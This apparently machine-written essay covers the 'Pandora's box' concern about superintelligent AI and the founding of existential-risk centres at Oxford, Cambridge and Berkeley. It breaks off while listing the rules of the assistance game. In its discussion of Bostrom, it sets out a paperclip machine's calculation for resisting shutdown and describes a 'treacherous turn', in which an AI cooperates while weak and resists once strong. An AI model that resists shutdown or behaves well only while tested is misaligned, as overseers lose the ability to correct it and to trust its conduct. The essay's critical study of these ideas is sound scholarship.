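# The "Pandora's box" concern about superintelligent machines, and how universities have responded to it

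## The concern and the university response in outline

In November 2012 Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, warned that the arrival of machines as intelligent as people might be a "Pandora's box" moment. He was speaking for the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he hoped to set up with the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype. Hui (2012) reported the plan on 25 November in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, and began by asking whether machines taking over the world was "just the stuff of science fiction".

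The remark comes from a University of Cambridge feature about the project. Price was talking about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. He said people should take seriously the possibility of "a 'Pandora's box' moment with AGI that, if missed, could be disastrous". In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a vessel and releases evils that nobody can put back. The phrase implies that precautions only help if people take them before that moment. Price claimed that such a moment is possible and that nobody can predict it with certainty. He gave no probability, and no date more specific than "this century or next". He saw this uncertainty as the reason to do the research.

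Price (2013) set out his grounds two months later in the New York Times, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. He argued that the level and shape of human intelligence are biological accidents, because a brain has to fit through a birth canal, survive a mobile life and run on little energy. That intelligence accounts for the success of the species, but technology is likely to get round its biological limits, either by altering human minds or by producing machines with comparable abilities. If so, the one thing that has stayed fixed through human history would change, and Price saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through in reasonable shape.

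Price's argument is about the burden of proof. He did not try to show that disaster was likely, and he had not yet seen a strong case for Tallinn's gloomier view that an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. The weak point is the claim that technology will get past the biological limits. Price argued that the brain is a physical object open to inspection, so anyone who understands how it works could in principle build something that does the same. He conceded that biology may already have reached some maximum, or that we may not understand the brain well enough for a long time. Dechter (2013), a programmer who had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, replied within the week in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried".

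### Earlier warnings, and some definitions

The worry was about sixty years old by then. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage "to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) added that people who start a machine too fast for them to interfere with had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

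A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces the current use of the word to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who deliberately left open how anyone would build one. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down AI systems whose actions matter to them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In 2013, Price used this term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks to the species that arise from human technology, which excludes asteroids and volcanoes.

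The "Pandora's box" concern is about a superintelligence that is out of control, with consequences for everyone that nobody can undo. These conditions can also occur separately. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner has lost control of a machine that is nowhere near superintelligent, and humanity is in no danger. Conversely, a superintelligence that people could still switch off would not be out of control.

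### Good's argument of 1965

The reasoning that connects the three goes back to I. J. Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it in a single paragraph, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
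2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

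The second step follows from the definition. The third does not, although Good wrote "unquestionably". It needs a further premise, that improvements do not get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Suppose the first redesign raises ability by an amount *g*, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. The total gain is *g*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is below 1, the total never passes *g*/(1 − *r*), so with *r* at one half it stays below 2*g*. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains have no ceiling. Good offered no argument about the value of *r* or about how long each round would take, which matters just as much for whether the rise is an explosion or a slow climb. He did discuss a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself bit by bit with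 new equipment, but this does not address diminishing returns.

The proviso in the fourth step introduces the risk of losing control. Oddly, Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way to control it. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the subject, noticed that writers who quote the paragraph nearly always omit this proviso. He restores it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The Cambridge feature also omits it, and changes Good's "last invention that man need ever make" to the last that mankind "will ever make", which sounds much more final.

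Good began his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to Barrat, he thought that the arms race, pollution and war had grown too complex for unaided human thinking. Using an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good valued the machine at a million Keyneses, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might also become redundant. His long-time assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but that is one person's recollection. Good was wrong about the timing, as he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His argument doesn't depend on a date, so the mistake doesn't refute it, but it does support Price's caution about prediction.

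The Cambridge feature wrongly says that Good wrote the paper for *New Scientist*. Virginia Tech, his later employer, records it as a reprint from volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a technical book series. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Price's written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament in April 2016, gives the same volume. The error may have arisen because Good did write for *New Scientist* in 1965. *The Mystery of Go* (Good, 1965) introduced the magazine's readers to the board game, and *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) mentions another article of that year, "Logic of Man and Machine". Good's *Advances in Computers* paper runs to some fifty pages, most of them about how brains and artificial neural networks might store meaning, and very few are about the intelligence explosion.

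### The gorilla comparison

Price used a more homely example, gorillas, to make the point. In the Cambridge feature, he asked readers to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species. He said gorillas are dying out, although people are not actively hostile to them, because people control the environment in ways that suit people and happen to be bad for gorillas. His argument relies on the premise that a modest difference in minds can produce an enormous difference in power. Bostrom said in a talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, that everything people have achieved depends on some relatively minor changes that made the human mind, and that any further change of that kind could have enormous consequences.

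The comparison with gorillas is a good reply to the common objection that a machine would have no reason to hate anyone. A machine could harm people without hating them, just as a logging company can harm apes without hating them. The comparison also illustrates loss of control from the losing side, because gorillas cannot now regain their position by their own efforts and depend on what people decide to do about them.

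The gorilla comparison is much weaker as evidence that the same thing will happen to people, and it gives neither a probability nor a date. Gorillas did not design human beings, choose their aims or test them before release, but people can at least attempt all of that with machines. People also crowd out gorillas because they need land and food, whereas a machine has no evolved appetites. The comparison therefore depends on another premise, that machines with very different aims would still try to acquire the resources people live on. The reasoning, which Burden and colleagues trace to the researcher Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom, is that staying in operation and acquiring more resources will usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that is. Price's example was an automated furniture factory that finds it can raise output astronomically by taking over things people need to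 survive. But this reasoning assumes that the machine pursues its goal as hard as it can. Burden and colleagues observe that human beings, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that, and they leave open whether a superintelligence would.

### How a university centre works

Price wanted a university to take up the concern partly because he knew it sounded far-fetched. Rees had sounded sceptical himself in *Our Final Century* (2003), where, as Burden and colleagues recount, he placed two leading prophets of runaway machine progress at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Price argued that if the risks are real, keeping them outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons adds to the danger. He thought Cambridge could give them "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

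Academic respectability comes with an administrative structure that greatly affects how long the work can last. A dedicated centre is a university unit whose stated purpose is to study existential or catastrophic risk. It usually has no legal existence of its own, so it cannot employ anyone or sign for a grant. Its host faculty does this instead. The host faculty is the department or faculty that employs the centre's staff and administers its money. Even a director who raises all of the centre's funding may need the faculty's agreement to advertise a job.

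The money comes as either fixed-term grants or endowments. A fixed-term grant pays for a project over a few years. An endowment is a capital sum that the university invests, spending only part of the return. For example, a grant of £1 million over five years pays for £200,000 of work a year. A donor would have to give £5 million to pay for the same work indefinitely, if the university spent 4 per cent of the endowment each year. New centres therefore tend to begin on grants and gifts. According to the NZ Herald, Tallinn provided the money for the Cambridge project.

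Most researchers at a grant-funded centre hold posts that end when the grant does, so it is sensible for them to start looking for their next job well before then. Permanent posts are scarce and mostly belong to ordinary departments; Price held a chair in philosophy while he helped to found the centre. A centre is also easy to close. A funder can decline to renew its grant, or the university's governing bodies can shut it outright. The host faculty can also refuse new posts or grants, so that the centre shrinks as contracts run out, without anyone having voted to abolish it. An independent institute has its own board and does not answer to a host faculty or a university's governing bodies, but it does not carry a university's name.

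The table gives the main dates. Those for the Singularity Institute and the founding at Oxford come from Burden and colleagues. The 2012 date for the Cambridge risk centre comes from an Australian National University notice for a lecture by Price.

| Year | Event | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence founded (from 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | Outside any university |
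| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute founded | Oxford |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk founded | Cambridge |
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens | Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI founded | Berkeley |
| 2019 | Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence opens | Stanford |
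| 2024 | Future of Humanity Institute closes | Oxford |

### Five views of what universities should do

Nobody involved thought one university could manage the problem alone. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, published in The Long and Short, people from both Cambridge centres wrote that it was far too large for any single institution, corporation or nation. In his 2016 evidence, Price asked the British government for a standing body to monitor the long-term future of AI. People hold five different views on what universities in particular should contribute.

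Oxford and Cambridge set up dedicated centres, on the view that no existing department is responsible for studying human survival. At Berkeley, the leading idea was that the danger lies in how engineers specify what a machine should do, which makes it a problem for computer science. The Leverhulme centre and Stanford's institute take a broader approach, in which the same people study both extreme risks and the effects of AI on work, law and daily life. Some critics think universities should not lend the concern their authority at all, because they consider the evidence too speculative and think the attention should go to harms already happening. Others accept the concern but would leave the work to companies, non-profit institutes and government bodies, because these can move faster than universities and the companies have the most capable machines to study.

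## The case for a dedicated centre, as at Oxford and Cambridge

The founders of the Oxford and Cambridge centres argued that uncertainty about a grave risk is a reason to study it, and that the work needed its own centre because no department was responsible for it. Price also wanted to use an old university's prestige to stop people dismissing the topic as science fiction.

### When uncertainty is a reason to study something

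Price told the University of Cambridge that the aim was "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones". This is an argument about expected value. If a research programme costs *C* and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by *d*, and the catastrophe would cause losses of *L*, the research is worth funding when *d* × *L* is greater than *C*. Human extinction makes *L* so large that the research is worth funding even if *d* is tiny.

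But the same calculation would justify research into almost any far-fetched way for humanity to end, as long as someone puts *d* above zero. The case for the research depends on whether it would lower the probability, and ignorance about the risk is no evidence that it would. The Oxford institute later adopted a stricter test. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, from 2016 its staff looked for questions that were critically important and unduly neglected, and on which they had "some idea for how to obtain an answer" or at least some new insight. Price's argument covers importance and neglect but includes very little about how to get an answer.

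The proposal for one of his first large grants, in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, goes slightly further, stating that these risks are hard to assess "because they have received little serious scientific attention". If that is the reason, more attention should help. But nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, and if the real obstacle is a lack of data, more attention may just produce more opinions. Oxford's experience gives some support to both views. The institute's researchers pioneered surveys of AI experts about future progress, and Sandberg mainly concludes from them that the experts disagree and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts anyway. Work on how a superintelligence would probably behave went better, because it produced premises that other people can check or dispute.

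Three people at the institute, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, gave a different reason for not dismissing unlikely disasters. When a calculated risk is tiny, the chance of a mistake in the calculation is often much larger. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the expert's reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. The three used this reasoning to criticise earlier safety assessments of particle accelerators. It applies equally well to a confident proof that superintelligence is impossible. It also applies to confident arguments that superintelligence would be fatal, although people who work at a centre for existential risk have less incentive to look for mistakes in those.

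### A subject without a department

On 30 August 2011 Tallinn spoke at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds physics research. He had no doubt that people would soon create an artificial intelligence superior to themselves, and he worried that it would wipe them out. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), posted the next day on the physics blog Backreaction, says that the blogger wished for "something intelligent to tell him" but did not know very much about the topic. That was a fair response, and most academics could have said the same.

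Sandberg says that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and that the Oxford institute started with none of these. Departments also judge job candidates by the standards of their own discipline, so a young researcher who spends three years on human extinction may find that nobody wants to employ a specialist in it. A dedicated centre can employ such researchers itself, at least for as long as it has money.

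The subject may already have a partial home in existing disciplines. Epidemiologists study pandemics, and many computer scientists would say that questions about what machines will do belong to them. The gap is in comparing different threats to the species and in thinking about machines that nobody has built yet. Working outside the disciplines also makes mistakes harder to catch. A physicist can expect other physicists to find an error, but in 2011 few people knew the arguments about superintelligence well enough to check them, and many of those few were friends or collaborators.

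### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom had joined Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), he heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, was planning to pay for research about the future at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. The institute's staff also liked to tell of a dinner at which he won Martin over, but nobody can confirm the story because Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013.

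Martin's gifts to Oxford totalled more than £70 million. They paid for what is now the Oxford Martin School, a group of research institutes that cut across the university's faculties. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the smaller ones, opened in 2005 with a three-year term. Sandberg puts its initial funding from the school, with extensions, at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. In the early years this supported three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

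The institute needed other income, and the European Union funded its first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008. The project dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford team worked on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve healthy people's minds. The institute planned to deliver what the grant required and spend the rest of the time on the questions its staff cared about most. Sandberg admits that they sometimes had to do less relevant research "just to pay the bills". Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so new recruits also needed work that conventional academics could understand.

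The institute also had its own interest in human enhancement. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members want to improve human biology radically, in 1998, and the institute promised on its first website to study how technology might "change human beings". Between November 2005 and July 2007 the staff published 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published a book of the same name. AI was one of several topics.

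### The turn to AI

By 2010 the enhancement work was ending. Academics and the public were still interested in it, but the staff thought enhancement would matter much less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. He found the problem of self-improving machines much deeper than he had expected, and AI eventually became the book's main subject.

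The institute held its first conference specifically on AI in January 2011. Participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a very new AI company. In 2011 and 2012 the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical research on how to build AI safely. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the keynote.

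The institute had very little secure funding. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) describes its finances a few months before the book came out. Beckstead worked for the institute and warns that he may be biased, but most of what he reports is basic financial information. The institute had an annual budget of about £700,000 and twelve staff, nine of them researchers. More than four fifths of the money came from two projects that would finish in August 2015 and April 2016. One of these paid Bostrom's salary, and nobody had yet found money to replace it. The institute had recently run down its reserves to keep two researchers on between grants.

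The institute found it much easier to raise money after *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. In 2015 its researchers received $1.8 million from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and the European Research Council later gave €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance. In 2018 the institute started a two-year scheme for young researchers. By then it had also received the first of its largest grants.

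### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's case builds on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If a machine can improve itself quickly enough, the first superintelligence could get so far ahead that neither people nor rival machines could stop it. The outcome would then depend on its goals. Bostrom spends most of the argument giving reasons not to expect such an intelligent machine to be wise, or even harmless.

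He begins with the orthogonality thesis, his claim that goals are independent of intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A program could, for example, generate possible plans, score each one by how many paperclips it would produce, and carry out the plan with the best score. A programmer could make this program much more intelligent by improving how it generates plans and predicts their results, without changing the scoring rule, so it would still aim only to produce paperclips.

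Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can reply that such a being has something more than intelligence in his sense, and that a machine could know what people consider right without having any motive to do it. A more serious limitation is that the thesis is about which machines are possible. Engineers choose and test the goals they give machines, so the machines they build may be much more benign than the range of possible machines would suggest. Sandberg concludes only that there is "no guarantee of beneficence", which removes a reassurance but doesn't show that a bad outcome is likely.

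The next claim, on which the gorilla comparison depends, is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Ough retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a machine tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output turns the whole earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It closely resembles Price's furniture factory example.

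Suppose a machine expects to make *V* paperclips if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. The probability that they will switch it off is *p*, and preventing them would mean making *c* fewer paperclips. The machine will make more paperclips on average by preventing shutdown whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. The calculation is the same if *V* counts theorems or cured patients, which is why Bostrom expects machines with very different goals to behave alike when faced with shutdown.

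A weak machine with dangerous goals has good reason to cooperate, because an attempt to resist would probably fail and lead people to scrap it. Once it is strong enough to succeed, that reason disappears. Bostrom calls the change from cooperation to resistance a "treacherous turn", and it means that good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later. If he is right, people may have to solve the problem of dangerous goals before they build the machine, much as Price's "Pandora's box" remark implied.

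On the other hand, *V* might be small. A machine that only has to make a hundred paperclips seems to have little use for a planet. Bostrom answers that it could never be completely certain it had made exactly a hundred, so it might go on acquiring resources to check. That follows only if the machine will spend any amount of effort on a minute gain in certainty, and a designer could presumably tell it to stop when it is reasonably sure. A designer could also try to give the machine a goal that includes letting people switch it off. Bostrom spends several chapters on ways of limiting what a superintelligence can do or choosing what it wants, and he finds difficulties with all of them.

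Bostrom's conclusion is therefore conditional. If someone builds a superintelligence that plans relentlessly towards an open-ended goal, and the goal is even slightly wrong, people are unlikely to get a second chance. The argument doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine. His book opens with an unfinished fable about some sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg so that they can raise an owl to help them with their nests. One suggests learning how to tame owls first, but the others ignore him.

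This work by Bostrom is the best evidence from either centre that studying the subject can achieve something. He needed about five years and colleagues to criticise his drafts, but no laboratory or powerful machine. An ordinary funder in 2009 would probably not have paid for it.

### From a taxi in Copenhagen to a centre in Cambridge

Price met Tallinn when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen, in the same summer as the conference, and later introduced him to Rees in Cambridge. Rees had supported the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student and taken part in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the control of weapons. He had also long pressed Cambridge to take on large questions of policy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021) describes a panel that included Rees and Tallinn. Tallinn said the founders had different aims. One wanted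 close links with the British government, another wanted to give the topic more impact in the world, and another wanted in-depth academic research. He did not say which founder held which view.

*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, from August 2013, explains that the founders had neither premises nor long-term funding when they announced the centre in November 2012. Price then contacted the Oxford institute, and in January 2013 the two groups applied together to the European Research Council to fund a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The application got through the first two rounds. By August 2013 the centre had a host, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, and an acting manager on loan from Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had trained as a geneticist.

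The European Research Council turned the application down, and in April 2014 the centre still had no research programme. Beckstead reports that Tallinn had given £60,000 to get it started. At Oxford's costs, that would have paid for roughly one researcher for one year. Another £24,000 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and work for the centre four days a week. Someone else had promised £50,000 a year for three years, but this was £20,000 a year less than the cost of one postdoctoral researcher. All three founders had other full-time commitments.

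The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a project under Price from October 2015 to September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists £1.8 million for a project with a nearly identical name, so this was probably the centre's first large grant. It also lists £0.8 million for a companion project, £0.3 million for one on technology and the global environment, and £1 million for a research centre on AI policy that Cambridge shared with Oxford.

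The 2012 founding date given for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is the year in which three well-known men announced a plan for it. Its first postdoctoral researchers started almost three years later, in September 2015, according to the centre's *About us* page. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives October 2014 as the start of his post as executive director, but *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for a national assessment of research, dates his employment by the university from April 2015. The centre later grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

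### Whether Cambridge's name helped

This delay makes the centre a useful test of Price's argument about respectability. The founders said openly that they wanted to use part of Cambridge's reputation as well as its intellectual resources, and for nearly three years they had mostly the reputation. Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers had joined the advisory board by August 2013. In March 2014, before the centre had hired anyone to study existential risks, Whitehead told newspaper readers in Hong Kong, in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*, of the founders' claim that such risks are real and "deserve serious study".

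Tallinn told the anniversary panel that in 2011 the field had lacked money, talent and reputation, and that academics needed all three before they would "bet" their careers on it. He said its reputation had since improved greatly, partly because there was now a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. This is plausible, but he was a founder speaking at an internal celebration. Rees gave some of the credit to Covid, which showed people that a global disaster can happen. AI had also progressed rapidly in the meantime.

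Lalitha Sundaram, one of the centre's earliest researchers, remembered things differently. She came from a Cambridge laboratory in synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. In her first week, magazine articles appeared about "supermen saving the world" and the top ten risks. They did not match the rigorous discussions inside the centre, and she worried that people would dismiss the centre as "flakey doom-mongering" or a vanity project. A famous name attracts journalists as well as researchers, and journalists prefer the parts that sound like science fiction. Sundaram believed that the field had become much more serious by 2021. If she is right, its reputation improved mainly because of the research, though the name may have been necessary to get the research started.

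Price's argument also has a gap. His claim that neglect adds to the danger holds only "to the extent" that the risks are significant. If they are not, making the subject respectable will draw able people and money into an empty field. A defender can answer that only a serious investigation could establish this, and that a negative result would be valuable. It might show, for example, that I. J. Good's premise about how quickly machines can improve themselves is false. But a centre with "existential risk" in its title, staffed by people on short contracts, is poorly placed to report that no such risk exists. Price's argument would be stronger if it included a plan for ending the work if the risks turned out to be insignificant.

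### Two designs

Bostrom built the Oxford institute around a few unusual people and tried to keep the rest of the university away from them. Staff did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted his researchers to work "with the smallest possible number of distractions", and compared them to jewels that each needed its own setting. They held few planning meetings and spent much of their time arguing in front of whiteboards. Contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent of those hired were offered an extension. He thinks this favoured people who loved the work over those who wanted a career. It must also have put off good researchers who needed more security.

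The centre never fully protected its researchers from outside demands. According to Beckstead, in 2014 only Bostrom and Dewey could concentrate almost entirely on what they thought most important, while funders placed fairly substantial constraints on the other researchers. Bostrom depended on the management staff to handle meetings and administration so that he could write. *Superintelligence* therefore shows what the design could do for one person, but it is harder to judge from these years how well it would have worked for a dozen.

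The Cambridge centre was meant to bring people together. Beckstead notes that its second priority, after finding money, was to build networks and add influential people to its advisory boards, so that it would be "powerful" academically and politically. The German government's scientific attaché approached it in October 2013, before it had any researchers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, this led to a joint meeting on existential risk in September 2014 and then to two workshops on biotechnology and influenza research. The centre also helped organise a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in 2015. By its own count, it has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects including the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

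A centre of this kind can start work with very little money, because most people at a workshop already have salaries elsewhere. It can also find allies who don't care about superintelligence. Price remarked that the centre's European contacts seemed "particularly interested in the bio-risk side". The drawback for anyone worried mainly about AI is that it shares a small staff with biological risks, environmental risks and the general management of dangerous technology. In 2016 Price and his colleagues launched the separate Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which works on AI alone.

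The two centres did not develop independently. The Oxford institute helped write Cambridge's first big grant application, Bostrom was one of its four lead applicants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh managed both centres at once for a time. He joined the Oxford group in 2011, when it had five full-time staff, and by his account it had sixteen when he left in 2015. A university that wanted to copy either design would have needed someone like Bostrom or Rees, and someone like Ó hÉigeartaigh to raise the money.

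## The case for treating it as a computer science problem, as at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who gave the keynote at Oxford's 2013 conference, thinks the danger comes from the standard way his field designs machines. If so, the people who teach and build AI have to change the design, because a separate institute for the future of humanity can't do it for them. Russell has more influence than most over how AI is taught, since he and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which more than 1,500 universities use, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

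### A flaw in the textbook

Russell calls the usual design the "standard model". A person states an objective, such as winning a game of chess or getting to the airport, and the machine works out which actions will achieve it. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports his view that this worked for so long because machines had few ways to do harm. If a robot can only roll around a laboratory and greet visitors, its designers can foresee most of the harm it could do. A more capable machine in the outside world may achieve its objective in a way nobody considered. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too.

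A machine can cause harm when its objective leaves out something that matters. If a car's only objective is to reach the airport as soon as possible, it will accept any amount of danger to save a second, because danger doesn't affect its score. The designer can keep adding penalties, for danger, noise or frightening cyclists, but has to think of everything before the machine exploits an omission. Russell believes nobody can do this for a powerful machine in the real world.

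Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same fault. But Bostrom was reasoning about almost any goal a machine might have, while Russell blames one particular design, which engineers could replace. That makes the problem much easier to work on in a university, because one researcher can propose another design and others can look for mistakes in it.

In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Russell admits that he missed the flaw himself. The first edition of the textbook, in 1994, presented the whole field as the study of agents. He did not notice that he was assuming an agent must maximise some fixed measure of performance, even though the book contained examples of badly chosen measures. He also says that no lecturer mentioned ethics in any course he took as a doctoral student.

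Russell's argument about how the danger arises from objectives doesn't depend on his figures for its size, which are much weaker. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he compared AI with European nuclear power plants, which must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year. Engineers at AI companies had told him that the risk of human extinction from their work was 60 or 70 per cent, and he concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Those figures give a factor of six or seven million, and he was comparing a yearly risk with what seems to be a total one. The engineers are anonymous, and their estimates can only be guesses. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the same panel, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", though she also wanted work on the risks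 to start now.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Russell. Open Philanthropy (2016), a funder that had made AI risk a major priority that year, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to start it. The other investigators were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and two computer scientists each at Cornell and the University of Michigan.

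Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had committed most of this or soon would, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The founding grant was $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

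Like Price, Open Philanthropy hoped that a university's name would make the work respectable. But it wanted the work to become an ordinary part of machine learning, with a well-funded centre making it easier for computer scientists to take up the subject. It also considered Russell more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. That was a good reason to back him, but it also meant the plan depended heavily on one person.

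The foundation Good Ventures lists two later grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The first, listed as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, was $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The second, listed as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, was $11,955,246 over five years, bringing the total with the founding grant to about $17.7 million. The 2021 grant works out at $2.4 million a year, roughly a third of what Russell had hoped to spend, and a five-year term from that date ends in 2026. Other donors have given far less. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed nearly $780,000 by June 2022 and Effective Altruism Funds just over $120,000. Like the other centres, then, it depends on a few private donors.

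The Berkeley centre has a much more secure place in its university than the centres for existential risk have in theirs. Russell (2023) describes it in *Progress Report* as part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab. Its professors hold posts in ordinary departments and its students earn doctorates in a recognised subject, so joining it carries much less career risk than joining a centre for existential risk. In the year to April 2023, its student researchers published 32 papers, and four students finished doctorates. One became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, one took a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, and the other two went to DeepMind and FAR.ai, a new organisation for AI safety research.

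The drawback is that students need to publish papers that other computer scientists want to read. The work that year included recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and methods for coordinating teams of machines. Some of this may one day help with superintelligence, but most of it would make sense to someone who had never heard of the "Pandora's box" concern.

The centre is still active. CHAI invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), on the Californian coast from 4 to 7 June 2026. The call for posters suggested fifteen topics, including language models, formal verification and AI governance. The assistance game, the centre's best-known idea, was only part of one topic, which also covered human-AI collaboration.

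### The assistance game

The assistance game replaces the fixed objective with one that the machine has to find out. Its inventors at Berkeley first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to earn a reward that its designers have defined. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. If a person gets out of bed early to make coffee, for example, coffee is probably worth more to that person than a few more minutes' sleep. The cooperative version is a game for two players, a person and a machine, with these rules:

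1. Both players get the same payoff, which is how well things turn out according to the person's preferences.
2. Only the person knows what those preferences are.
3. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and revises the probabilities as it observes what the person does and says.

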